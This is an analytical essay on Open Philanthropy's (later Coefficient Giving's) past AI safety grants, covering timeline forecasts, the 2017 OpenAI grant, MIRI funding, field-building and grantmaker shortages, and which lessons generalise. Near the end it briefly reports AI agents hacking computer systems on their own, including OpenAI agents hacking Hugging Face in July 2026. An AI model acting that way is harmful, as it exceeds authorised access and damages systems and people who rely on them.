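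The Oxford half of the charge has a better answer. In 2017, Toby Ord asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probabilities for AGI as curves, without seeing each other's. He listed the eight median dates in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Five fell between 2032 and 2035, one was 2024, and the others were 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill remembered Ord's median as fifteen years away, which was close to the seventeen on Ord's curve, but the difference shows why the curves are better evidence than memory.

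Open Philanthropy funded the institute and could have asked for Ord's curves, or run the same exercise itself in an afternoon. MacAskill recalls that close advisers to its staff had timelines of ten to twenty years at the time, and that some leading safety researchers argued for five years, which would have meant AGI in 2022. A funder that listened to everyone around it in 2017 would have heard some dates that were too early and others that now look too late. It could not reasonably have concluded that AI within twenty years was a fringe idea.

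### Did those beliefs control the money?

Shlegeris answered that most of the foundation's AI safety funding was aimed at futures where AI arrived sooner and was more dangerous than Yudkowsky described. Many staff gave those futures extra weight because they thought them easier to influence. If staff had planned only for AI that was more than thirty years away and less than 10% likely to go wrong, he wrote, the programme would have looked very different. The former CHAI researcher similarly said that people who fund technical research nearly always prefer to prepare for early or dangerous AI, so a later median forecast for AI's arrival changes few of their grants.

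Their argument makes sense, and it matches what Dewey said in 2017. But whether Shlegeris's "most" is right depends on how one counts field-building. Only 17% of the money to the six main recipients went to purely short-horizon work, but 92% could have helped with early AI if field-building serves both horizons. The grant pages rarely mention a date, so we can't tell from them what staff were aiming at. The CHAI researcher's point also doesn't cover policy, though CSET alone received 59% of the money.

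Yudkowsky was not persuaded. His opening post had compared the foundation to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who tells passengers heading for the lifeboats that the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within a week. He repeated the comparison and added that when people who doubt the danger offer money "just in case", it tends to produce papers that do more harm than good. Shlegeris objected that the man in the suit was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink quickly.

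The charge was originally about which beliefs steered the money, which could be checked against grant records. By then it had become a claim that a doubtful funder spoils the research it pays for. Yudkowsky suggested that the foundation might select researchers who agree with it, or that researchers might sense what it wants to hear, but he had no estimate of how much each contributed.

Each side offered one memory on this point. The CHAI researcher recalled asking someone from the foundation what they believed about a question, and the person refused to answer so that grantees wouldn't adapt their views to fit. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views would govern MIRI's chances of funding. Both memories could be accurate, since different staff in different years could easily have withheld the foundation's opinions from one grantee and shared them with another.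 Emails from the time might show this, but until someone produces them, neither memory should count for much.

Yudkowsky also suggested that the superforecasters gave AI almost no chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 because they were telling the foundation what it wanted to hear. Their forecasts of training costs contradict this. Cotra's report had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Two years after the report, the superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2050 to cost $300 million. If they had been trying to please the foundation, their forecasts would have been closer to its own. Yudkowsky accepted that he should move somewhat towards thinking the superforecasters had been honestly wrong.

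### Good predictions and good decisions

Karnofsky allowed that his timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the later change was. His main reply was that excellent forecasts are neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions. He had felt that a 10% to 50% chance of AI by 2036 was plenty of reason to act urgently, and he had tried to spend only as much effort on forecasting as his decisions required. He pointed to his planning for AI arriving in ten, five and three years.

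He also argued that following the advice of the people with the shortest timelines would often have made the grants worse. As he remembers it, many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy. Others wanted the foundation to treat dollars spent as a score to maximise, an attitude he would not want more of even if AGI were a year away.

The distinction between predictions and decisions is correct, and it makes Yudkowsky's case harder, because a bad median forecast would not by itself show that any grant was wrong. It also doesn't show that Karnofsky's decisions were good. His view that more policy work was the better choice may be partly influenced by how important AI policy has since become. So far, the only evidence that he planned for three, five and ten years is a recollection, which is the most important one in the exchange. A memo listing the "three-year" grants,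 with dates, would answer much of the criticism.

He also noted that very few people had countered his probabilities with equally specific ones that now look better, and he credited Kokotajlo as an exception. This is a fair defence against the charge that the right answer was obvious, but it does little to answer the charge that he should have looked harder, since Ord's colleagues had drawn specific curves in 2017 without publishing them.

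Everyone quoted here has something at stake. Karnofsky ran the programme, Shlegeris and the CHAI researcher worked for organisations it funded, and Yudkowsky co-founded one that it funded less than it might have. Owen Cotton-Barratt saw the foundation's reports as honest attempts to work things out in public, but he belonged to the Oxford circle that Yudkowsky was criticising. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff had been earnest, but said people should aspire to more than "earnest error". The staff's sincerity doesn't show that they reasoned well, because careless people can be sincere too.

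The specific decisions are easier to judge. One test is whether a decision would still count as a mistake if AI had stalled in 2020. If it wouldn't, the critic is probably objecting to the outcome.

### Relying on biological anchors

The foundation committed much of the money too early for Cotra's report to have influenced it. She did most of the work on the report from May 2019 onwards. By then the foundation had awarded about $98 million (57%) of the $173 million that went to the six main recipients. The report could have shaped later grants, including CSET's renewal in 2021, but nobody in the exchange named a grant that it changed.

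The former CHAI researcher defended the method as flawed but better than any other way of predicting AI. Another participant objected that the best available argument can still be weak, and that a weak argument should barely change anyone's estimate because equally weak ones probably exist for many other dates. The researcher agreed in principle, but thought the report's framework had a medium chance of being broadly sound and was a better guide than intuition.

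The same researcher identified the assumption that most needed checking, which was that the gap between nature's designs and human ones is about the same in different fields. Comparing brains with computers works only if this is true. The evidence for it was an eight-page document covering a limited set of examples. Someone could have added more examples, or repeated the comparison with machines from 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap stayed steady. The researcher thought that the few people able to do this had better things to do. That may be true, but the foundation still had tens of millions of dollars to allocate and could have paid one of them to do it.

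Cotra's decision to publish a median of 2050 for transformative AI was not a mistake. If AI had stalled, many people would now be calling that forecast alarmist. The forecast also hasn't been refuted, because Cotra defined transformative AI as software able to make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who joined the discussion, still expects that around 2045.

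Giving single values to uncertain inputs was a mistake, and would have been one even if AI had stalled, because it hides the chance of late dates as well as early ones. Most of the error about algorithms is excusable, since only later measurements revealed it. Cotra's nearly tenfold error about the price of computing is not excusable, because the price could have been looked up at the time.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

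Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is the best documented of these decisions and the most disputed. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, including a say in the lab's approach to safety and governance. It also said it had disagreed with how OpenAI first described the risks.

Results are an especially bad guide to the quality of the 2017 decision to fund OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he was back within days. Someone judging the grant by whether it had helped to build an independent board could have gone from praising it to condemning it in a week, although nothing about the 2017 decision had changed.

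The first of two weaknesses visible from the start was a conflict of interest. The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The foundation was right to disclose this, but the disclosure doesn't show that anyone without such ties had compared the grant with other ways of spending $30 million. A Delaware court would not give directors with this kind of conflict the usual benefit of the doubt, and people evaluating the grant shouldn't give it to the foundation.

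The second weakness is that the foundation's influence might not have lasted long enough. The money covered three years. If the 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was spread evenly over the period, only about 1.5 percentage points of it fell within those years. The grant therefore made sense mainly if early governance decisions would persist, or if the foundation had a plan for keeping its influence after the money ran out.

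If AI had stalled, the grant would look like a wasted hedge, but that wouldn't make it a mistake. Both weaknesses would remain, and the second would be worse, because the influence would have lapsed even longer before it was needed. Buying influence was a defensible bet, but the foundation made it through a poor process. The foundation's defenders can't argue that nobody could have known how important OpenAI would become, because the grant was worth making only if that was a real possibility.

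### The size of the 2016 grant to MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. According to a participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the grant report said that any amount up to $1.5 million would have been reasonable, and that the foundation chose the lowest because of the signal it would send. The participant had also heard a rumour that academics looked down on MIRI and that the foundation feared for its own credibility. Readers can check the stated reason against the grant report, but the rumour is second-hand and should carry no weight.

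It can be reasonable to choose a grant's size for the signal it sends, since a foundation trying to interest university researchers in AI safety has reason not to appear to endorse work it doubts. But this foundation had already published its reservations about MIRI's research, so academics could learn of its doubts without MIRI losing any money. It is hard to see what withholding another $1 million added.

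The speed of AI progress hardly affects this verdict, because slower progress would have given both MIRI's theory and the foundation's good standing with universities more time to produce results. MIRI has since shifted mostly from technical research to warning the public. The foundation's defenders would also be using hindsight if they cited this shift as evidence that the small grant was wise, because nobody at the foundation knew in 2016 that it would happen.

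At worst this was a small error. The difference was about 0.6% of the money the six recipients got, and the foundation made a much larger grant the following year. The decision matters mainly as possible evidence of the foundation's motives. If the foundation also sized other grants to protect its reputation, Yudkowsky's suspicion that it cared too much about how it looked would be more plausible.

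### Academic field-building

Field-building grants would look excellent if AI progress had stalled. CHAI's students would be running research groups before anyone needed their results, and CSET would have had decades to train advisers. Anyone who condemns these grants simply because AI progressed faster is judging the outcome rather than the reasoning behind the grants.

The remaining criticism is about how the foundation divided its money, and it depends on which probability of early AI the foundation should have used. With a 10% chance and three times the leverage, it needed only about 10 cents of early value from each dollar of field-building. With the median estimate of Ord's colleagues, roughly an even chance by 2034, it would have needed about 70 cents. Few people would claim that much for a new doctoral programme. The foundation didn't have to accept the views of eight people in Oxford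 over surveys of hundreds of researchers, but it should have asked how useful its grants would be if the eight were right.

The published justifications for the main field-building grants also never apply Dewey's twenty-year test. A funder should use its own stated test, so unless staff applied it in private, the omission would be a fault no matter how fast AI advanced.

The early grants still look sound. In 2016 the field had few researchers and few projects ready for money, and it needed people whether AI came early or late. The grants from 2020 onwards are harder to defend, because scaling laws and GPT-3 had made it more plausible that AI would arrive early, yet the balance of the grants stayed much the same. We can't tell from the public record whether that was poor reasoning or a considered judgement that CSET would be useful quickly.

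### Too few people to assess technical grants

In September 2023, Cotra wrote in a reply under Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that she was the only person at the foundation who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. She had started making grants in November 2022 and had no team, though one person was due to join in October 2023. She had spent her first months on researchers who lost funding when Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed. She had put off inviting open applications because she couldn't have kept up with them.

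Another reader asked whether this meant that the foundation had almost no full-time technical grantmakers before then. Cotra does not appear to have answered. Someone else recalled that Dewey had been a programme officer for several years, was there in 2017 and had left by May 2021. That suggests, but does not prove, a gap of at least eighteen months. Other staff sometimes made technical grants, and somebody must have assessed Redwood Research, which the foundation began funding in 2021.

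The evidence for a staff shortage in 2023 is a dated statement from the person doing the job, but for earlier years it is only a bystander's memory. If the earlier shortage was real, it is the most likely of the five to have been a plain mistake, because more staff would have been useful whether AI came early or late. They could have found projects, compared grants with their alternatives and changed course after a surprise. The foundation also could not claim that nobody knew about the shortage, since it knew how many staff it had.

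In 2021 the foundation awarded about $13 million to CHAI and its doctoral fellows. If another grantmaker had cost $250,000 a year, making that money 2% more useful would have covered the cost, even if the new hire hadn't found any new projects.

In the foundation's defense, someone good enough to judge technical research may do more in a small field by carrying it out, and Karnofsky was right that a foundation shouldn't spend money merely because it has it. But neither point explains why a cause the foundation called a top priority had one such person in 2023. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, replying to the same post, guessed that a shortage of grantmakers was holding the foundation back, but wasn't sure it was trying very hard to hire. Job advertisements and staff lists from 2017 to 2022 would show whether it had tried earlier.

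## Decide which lessons apply to other portfolios

Hiring more people to assess grants would have helped whether AI sped up or stalled, so a funder in any field could learn from that mistake. Much of the other advice people draw from the AI safety portfolios helps only someone who knows what happened next. "Fund work that pays off quickly" is excellent advice if AI comes early and poor advice if it doesn't. Three questions help to sort the useful lessons from the rest:

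1. Could a funder have stated the lesson and followed it before 2022?
2. Would a funder who followed it also have done well if AI progress had stalled?
3. Can a funder follow it without knowing which research direction will succeed?

Asking what a funder could have done at the time guards against hindsight bias, and imagining that AI stalled guards against outcome bias. The question about research directions helps identify advice that sounds like a general principle but only recommends the direction that succeeded. A lesson can still be sound if following it would lose money when AI stalls, provided a funder would have accepted that loss in advance, as people do when they buy fire insurance.

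Berger gave two arguments for the early AI grants in an interview with Ben Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). He said the bets had "aged really well", but that doesn't help other funders, who can't know how their own bets will turn out. He also said the foundation originally reasoned that a low probability of a very large outcome justified its attention. A funder could use that argument in 2016, and it would still be sound if AI had stalled.

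The table applies the three questions to eleven lessons. Advice such as "answer emails promptly" would pass, so a useful lesson must also be likely to change some grants.

| Lesson | Usable before 2022? | Good if AI stalled? | Works without knowing the winner? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight futures by leverage as well as probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Prefer work that is useful at several horizons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
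| Fund people who disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Record dated beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Set triggers for reallocation in advance | Yes | Yes, with some false alarms | Yes | Pass |
| Keep staff and reserves that can expand quickly | Yes | Yes, at the cost of some salaries | Yes | Pass |
| Hold investments that gain if AI comes early | Yes | Only as a small share of assets | Yes | Pass, with limits |
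| Always bet on short timelines | Yes | No | Yes | Fail |
| Forecasts always undershoot | No, the evidence was mixed | No | Yes | Fail |
| Follow whoever was right last time | Yes | No, it would favour other people | No | Fail |
| Theory was wasted | No | No | No | Fail |

### Spreading money across possible futures

By 2015, before most of the grants were made, Cotton-Barratt had published the argument for weighting futures by leverage. The lesson is to estimate the leverage in each future without assuming that it is higher if AI comes early. If early AI has a 10% chance and three times the leverage, and field-building doesn't help in that case, the allocation formula puts a quarter of the money into short-horizon work. If AI then stalls, the other three quarters is still in work that suits that outcome.

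Funding work that is useful at several time horizons reduces the need to choose between them. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger describes a $250,000 grant from 2019 to a student side project that wanted to run a summer programme for software engineers. Its first cohort under the name MATS had five fellows. It now trains cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The example shows that field-building can produce results within seven years, but not how often such grants work, because Berger picked it for its success. A funder in 2019 knew that a summer course takes less time than a doctorate, and could have preferred short courses for that reason alone.

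Funding people who disagree protects against a mistake that everyone in a field shares. Berger and Oehlsen give the example of two papers on whether language models help people make biological weapons. One found that models could help people with little laboratory training develop pathogens, and the other found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. The foundation had funded the groups behind both papers. Funding people who disagreed about AI timelines would have been useful too.

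Several independent funders guard against blind spots better than one funder that chooses all the dissenters. According to rough figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and the other funders listed gave roughly $150 million combined. A blind spot at Coefficient Giving could still leave a gap that nobody else has the money to fill.

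### Investments that pay more when money is more useful

A funder with savings can also choose investments that do well if AI comes early. Suppose it has $100 million, there is a 10% chance that AI comes early, and a dollar does three times as much good in that case. An ordinary fund grows by 5% either way. A fund of AI companies grows by 50% if AI comes early and not at all otherwise, so it also grows by 5% on average.

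Measured in millions of dollars spent in the late case, the ordinary fund is worth 105 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 126 and the AI fund is worth 150 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.9 = 135. The AI fund does 7% more good for the same expected return because its profits arrive when they are most useful.

The numbers are invented, and real AI shares might already be too expensive for the bet to work. The profits could also come too late to spend, and the savings would lose growth if AI stalls. A funder that owns AI companies also has a conflict of interest when it pays people to criticise them. These are all reasons to limit the investment to part of the savings.

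Funders should also ask who else becomes rich if AI comes early. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once the two companies go public. If even a little of that went to AI safety, an extra dollar from an older funder would be worth much less than the example assumes, and people able to spend the money well could be scarcer than the money itself.

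### Writing beliefs down

Dated records would have settled several disputes about what Open Philanthropy's staff believed. Such records are easy to keep, and they would have been just as useful if AI had stalled, since they would have shown who had exaggerated its progress.

Precise wording matters as much as the date of a forecast. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence published forecasts for AI that year. Its follow-up, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), reports that by early March, the forecast for how long a software task AI could complete already seemed clearly too conservative. Another forecast, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, also seemed to have failed until a closer look showed that the result was more ambiguous. A funder recording beliefs to guide its grants should first have someone else read the wording and say what would count as a miss.

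Publishing a hash of the text works for beliefs that must stay private, but someone could publish hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true. An organisation can prevent this by numbering its hashes and promising to release every text by a fixed date.

### A trigger worked through

A funder can decide in advance what would make it review its grants. By August 2021, Steinhardt's forecasting contest had produced 90% intervals for four benchmark scores due the following June. A funder could have decided then to review its allocation if any score fell outside its interval. *AI Forecasting One Year In* reported the results in July 2022, and the scores on competition maths and academic exams were both above their intervals. The review would have started that month, more than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

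The trigger should start a review and leave the decision to people, because a maths score doesn't show when transformative AI will arrive. The reviewers would mainly check whether the funder's probabilities were still reasonable. At Open Philanthropy, they could have asked Cotra, who announced in August 2022 that she had raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

With a leverage of 3, and field-building worth half as much if AI comes early, that change raises the best share of the budget for purely short-horizon work from zero to 24%. If field-building is worth nothing if AI comes early, the share rises from 35% to 62%. Either increase would have been large, but it could only have applied to new money, because CSET had received three years of funding in August 2021 and CHAI's 2021 grant covered five years.

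#### False alarms

Even perfectly calibrated forecasters miss a 90% interval one time in ten. With four independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one miss in a year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so this one-miss trigger would cause a false alarm about every third year. Requiring two misses would reduce that to about 5% of years. The two-miss rule would also have fired in July 2022, but the contest's interface may have made the interval for the exam scores too narrow. With a wider interval, there might have been only one miss, and the rule would not have fired when the funder needed it.

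Whether to accept more false alarms depends on how much grantmaking each review delays. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. A review that takes one person a month would therefore delay about $2.5 million in grants. One false alarm every three years would delay less than $1 million a year on average, and those grants would still be made. The foundation awarded about $60 million to its six main recipients in 2021, so the delay from the looser rule looks acceptable.

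A false alarm does harm if the funder feels obliged to act on it. Grantees can't hire if their funding changes with every benchmark result, so reviewers need to be free to conclude that nothing should change.

#### Choosing a trigger without hindsight

This trigger is easy to recommend now because we know it worked. A funder in 2021 might instead have based its trigger on one of the contest's two image and video benchmarks, and that trigger would not have fired. Or the funder might have watched computing hardware, where the forecasts it had commissioned from Metaculus turned out to overestimate growth. The fair lesson is to set several triggers on different kinds of evidence, including some that would move money towards slower work.

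The funder also has to replace the forecasts after a miss. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* shows that Steinhardt's updated ranges comfortably included both language-model results for June 2023, so a funder using them would have had no second alarm. A funder that kept relying on the original forecasters might have had a second alarm, because they underestimated the exam scores again.

Triggers are useless if they are vague or easy to abandon. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) describes both problems in AI companies' safety commitments. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but no test can measure that chance. Anthropic set conditions for releasing dangerous models, then backtracked in 2026. The post suggests having an independent body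 run the tests and requiring public notice before anyone weakens a threshold. A funder could apply this on a small scale by publishing the benchmark, the interval and the name of the person who must call the review.

### Having enough people to act

A review in July 2022 would have achieved little if nobody had time to find better grants. Open Philanthropy's later experience suggests this was a real danger. Peter Favaloro, who set up a new team for technical safety grants, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this funding for a year or two. He added that when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

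The foundation could not fix the shortage quickly. Berger reports that it tried and failed to hire a senior outsider with long experience in technical AI safety, so Favaloro took over the grants in late 2024. Berger says this hiring difficulty was one reason spending was too slow, and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants was another. A funder that waits for a surprise before recruiting may lose a year or more.

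More staff led to more grants. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, reports that the technical team tripled in size within a year and roughly tripled its grants. The team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same, although it was judging its own work. It still had only three people investigating grants. When Mendel received his offer, he was told that no other candidates were left.

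New staff also brought knowledge that changed what the team could fund. A colleague wrote in reply that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models. Mendel knew these subjects better, so he could attract stronger proposals and assess them faster. A funder with no one who understands a subject may neglect it without deciding to.

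#### Is the shortage real?

Muehlhauser wrote that if the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit unspent for another year. Scott Alexander disagreed, saying he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to assess grants, and they manage to distribute millions of dollars, so Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same.

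Muehlhauser answered that some organisations wanted money from other funders, some could use more money but not effectively enough to meet the foundation's standard, and others were waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them. He expected the new staff to spend much of their time working out what was missing and recruiting founders to build it, which takes far longer than answering applications.

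This reply explains why temporary staff can't do the whole job, but it also supports Alexander's point about the queue. Someone hired for two months could assess a renewal for a well-known organisation, which would give the foundation's permanent staff more time to recruit founders. Muehlhauser and Mendel were advertising jobs, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Berger's admission that spending was too slow is better evidence, because it reflects badly on his own organisation.

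Manifund, a small funding platform, keeps spare grantmaking capacity without adding staff by giving experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to grant as they see fit. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes how four of these experts gave $143,200 in late 2023 to a team with a new theory-based approach to interpretability. The team says the money let it start months earlier. One of the four had mentored the team's leader and knew things about him that an outside funder would have had to find out. Such ties speed up decisions but also create conflicts of interest, so they suit small first grants better than large renewals.

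If AI had stalled, extra grantmakers could have evaluated old grants or worked on the foundation's other causes. The main risk of hiring them is that they will lower their standards to stay busy. Judging them on the quality of their decisions, including their rejections, would reduce that risk.

### Coefficient Giving's approach in 2026

Coefficient Giving now follows several of the lessons that pass. Berger's 2025 letter describes spreading bets across work that "seems robustly good across many different futures", without relying on a single theory of how to make AI go well. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), one team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others hedge across different dates. This resembles Cotton-Barratt's 2015 suggestion of separate efforts for early and late AI.

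The foundation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building also grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. Even so, the foundation says staff time is the main limit on its impact.

The main weakness of the 2017 OpenAI grant was that nobody without personal ties seems to have compared it with other uses of the money. Having a single approver speeds up grants but makes that mistake easier to repeat. Speed matters most for small grants to people choosing between job offers. For the largest grants, a second reviewer with no connection to the recipient would add little delay.

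The head of the foundation's AI and biosecurity grants explains the growth partly by saying that people who took short timelines seriously are "looking increasingly correct". That would be a poor reason by itself, but she also thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes much longer. The post says that the foundation will keep growing as long as it finds projects worth backing. It names no AI result that would make the foundation slow down or return to slower work. Naming such a result would take little effort, and Berger himself notes in the letter that expecting a trend to continue is how bubbles form.

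### Lessons that depend on the outcome

Before 2022, a funder could have followed the advice "always bet on short timelines." MacAskill recalls some researchers holding five-year timelines. A funder who staked everything on those timelines in 2017 would have run out of money around the time ChatGPT appeared, so the advice would have failed even though AI did advance quickly.

The evidence at the time did not show that forecasts always underestimate AI progress. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar result for the researchers surveyed in 2016. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals, because AI had not beaten people at the video game Angry Birds as soon as they expected. A funder who corrected for past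 errors in 2021 might have moved its expected dates for AI progress later, just before language models improved much faster than forecast. Wider ranges would have helped whether progress was faster or slower than expected.

Predicting AI and choosing good safety research are different skills, so "follow whoever was right last time" may not be a good rule for choosing research. Berger writes that people with short timelines have predicted AI much better than he has, and *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) argues for trusting the AI safety community on the same grounds. One commenter on that post replied that, as an outsider, they couldn't name a breakthrough in making AI safe by either MIRI or Redwood Research, though that may be unfair to both organisations. Even within forecasting, Kokotajlo did better on language models than on politics.

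The rule also leads funders to follow different people depending on what happened. If AI had stalled in 2020, sceptics such as Andrew Ng would have been right, and funders following the rule would have left the field. A track record should count for something, but mainly on questions like the ones the person got right.

### Was theory wasted?

MIRI's theoretical work seems easy to dismiss in hindsight, because modern AI grew out of deep learning and owes little to the mathematics of idealised agents. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2026 series *What just happened?* He argues that the field stopped searching for deep scientific understanding in favour of improving existing systems, and that in doing so safety researchers did much to make AI more capable. He considers the theory of agents the only part of the field that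 is reliably good to promote. Ngo discloses that he now works on that theory himself, and says he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

Ngo also criticises Open Philanthropy for giving MIRI so little. MIRI had warned about AI long before most researchers did, and he thinks a funder willing to back long shots should have taken this as strong evidence of deep understanding and funded MIRI generously. This again amounts to telling funders to follow whoever turned out to be right. Ngo's argument about Dewey is better. In 2017, Dewey gave the lack of support for MIRI's theory among AI researchers as a reason against a larger grant. Ngo objects that these researchers did not yet take the danger seriously. Anyone could have raised that objection in 2017, and it would apply even if AI progress had since stalled.

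People who replied to Ngo disagreed about almost every part of the verdict. One early contributor to the theory wrote that it has little connection to the AI systems people are building now, and called it an extremely fun field of mathematics. Another person thought that practical safety research had become surprisingly good in the past two or three years. Ngo found this bizarre, given a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked computer systems on their own. Much of the research that seemed most promising to this person was mathematical, and Ngo counted it in favour of theory. So whether theory was wasted depends partly on which research counts as theory.

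*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* doubts that the field had a better option. It argues that a new way of thinking rarely replaces an old one without experiments to support it, and that AI systems provided the most convincing experiments only after 2024. If so, more money for theory in 2016 might have produced good ideas that few people outside the field accepted.

Opinions about how hard it is to make AI safe have also changed within months. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that one researcher quit his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative work. In January, a programme director at a British government research agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Then in July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over several days. Someone judging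 MIRI's grants by the mood of the field could have reached different verdicts in January and August, even though the grants hadn't changed.

### What AI mathematics does to slow research

AI's progress in mathematics makes the verdict on theory even less settled. By mid-2026, *Hurtling through 2026* was describing dozens of theorems proved by AI. If AI can do much of the work of proving theorems, research that once needed decades might take far less time.

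Suppose a theory needs 200 person-years of work, which would take ten researchers 20 years. If AI can do nine tenths of that work almost immediately, the same ten people can finish in two years. The programme has then moved from long-horizon to short-horizon work, though its aims are the same.

A proof that took a MIRI researcher a year in 2016 may now take little work to produce, so there was less to gain from paying for it early. But a good question or definition from 2016 may have become more valuable, because machines can now work on it. How much this helps depends on whether proofs were the main obstacle. Ngo thinks science advances mostly through new concepts, and a correct proof about an idealised agent doesn't show that the definition of an agent fits a real AI system.

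This can justify the original grants only if the funder expected it, but it matters for grants made now. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. If AI can soon prove most of what such an institute needs, the mathematicians will be most useful for choosing which statements are worth proving and checking that those statements describe real systems.
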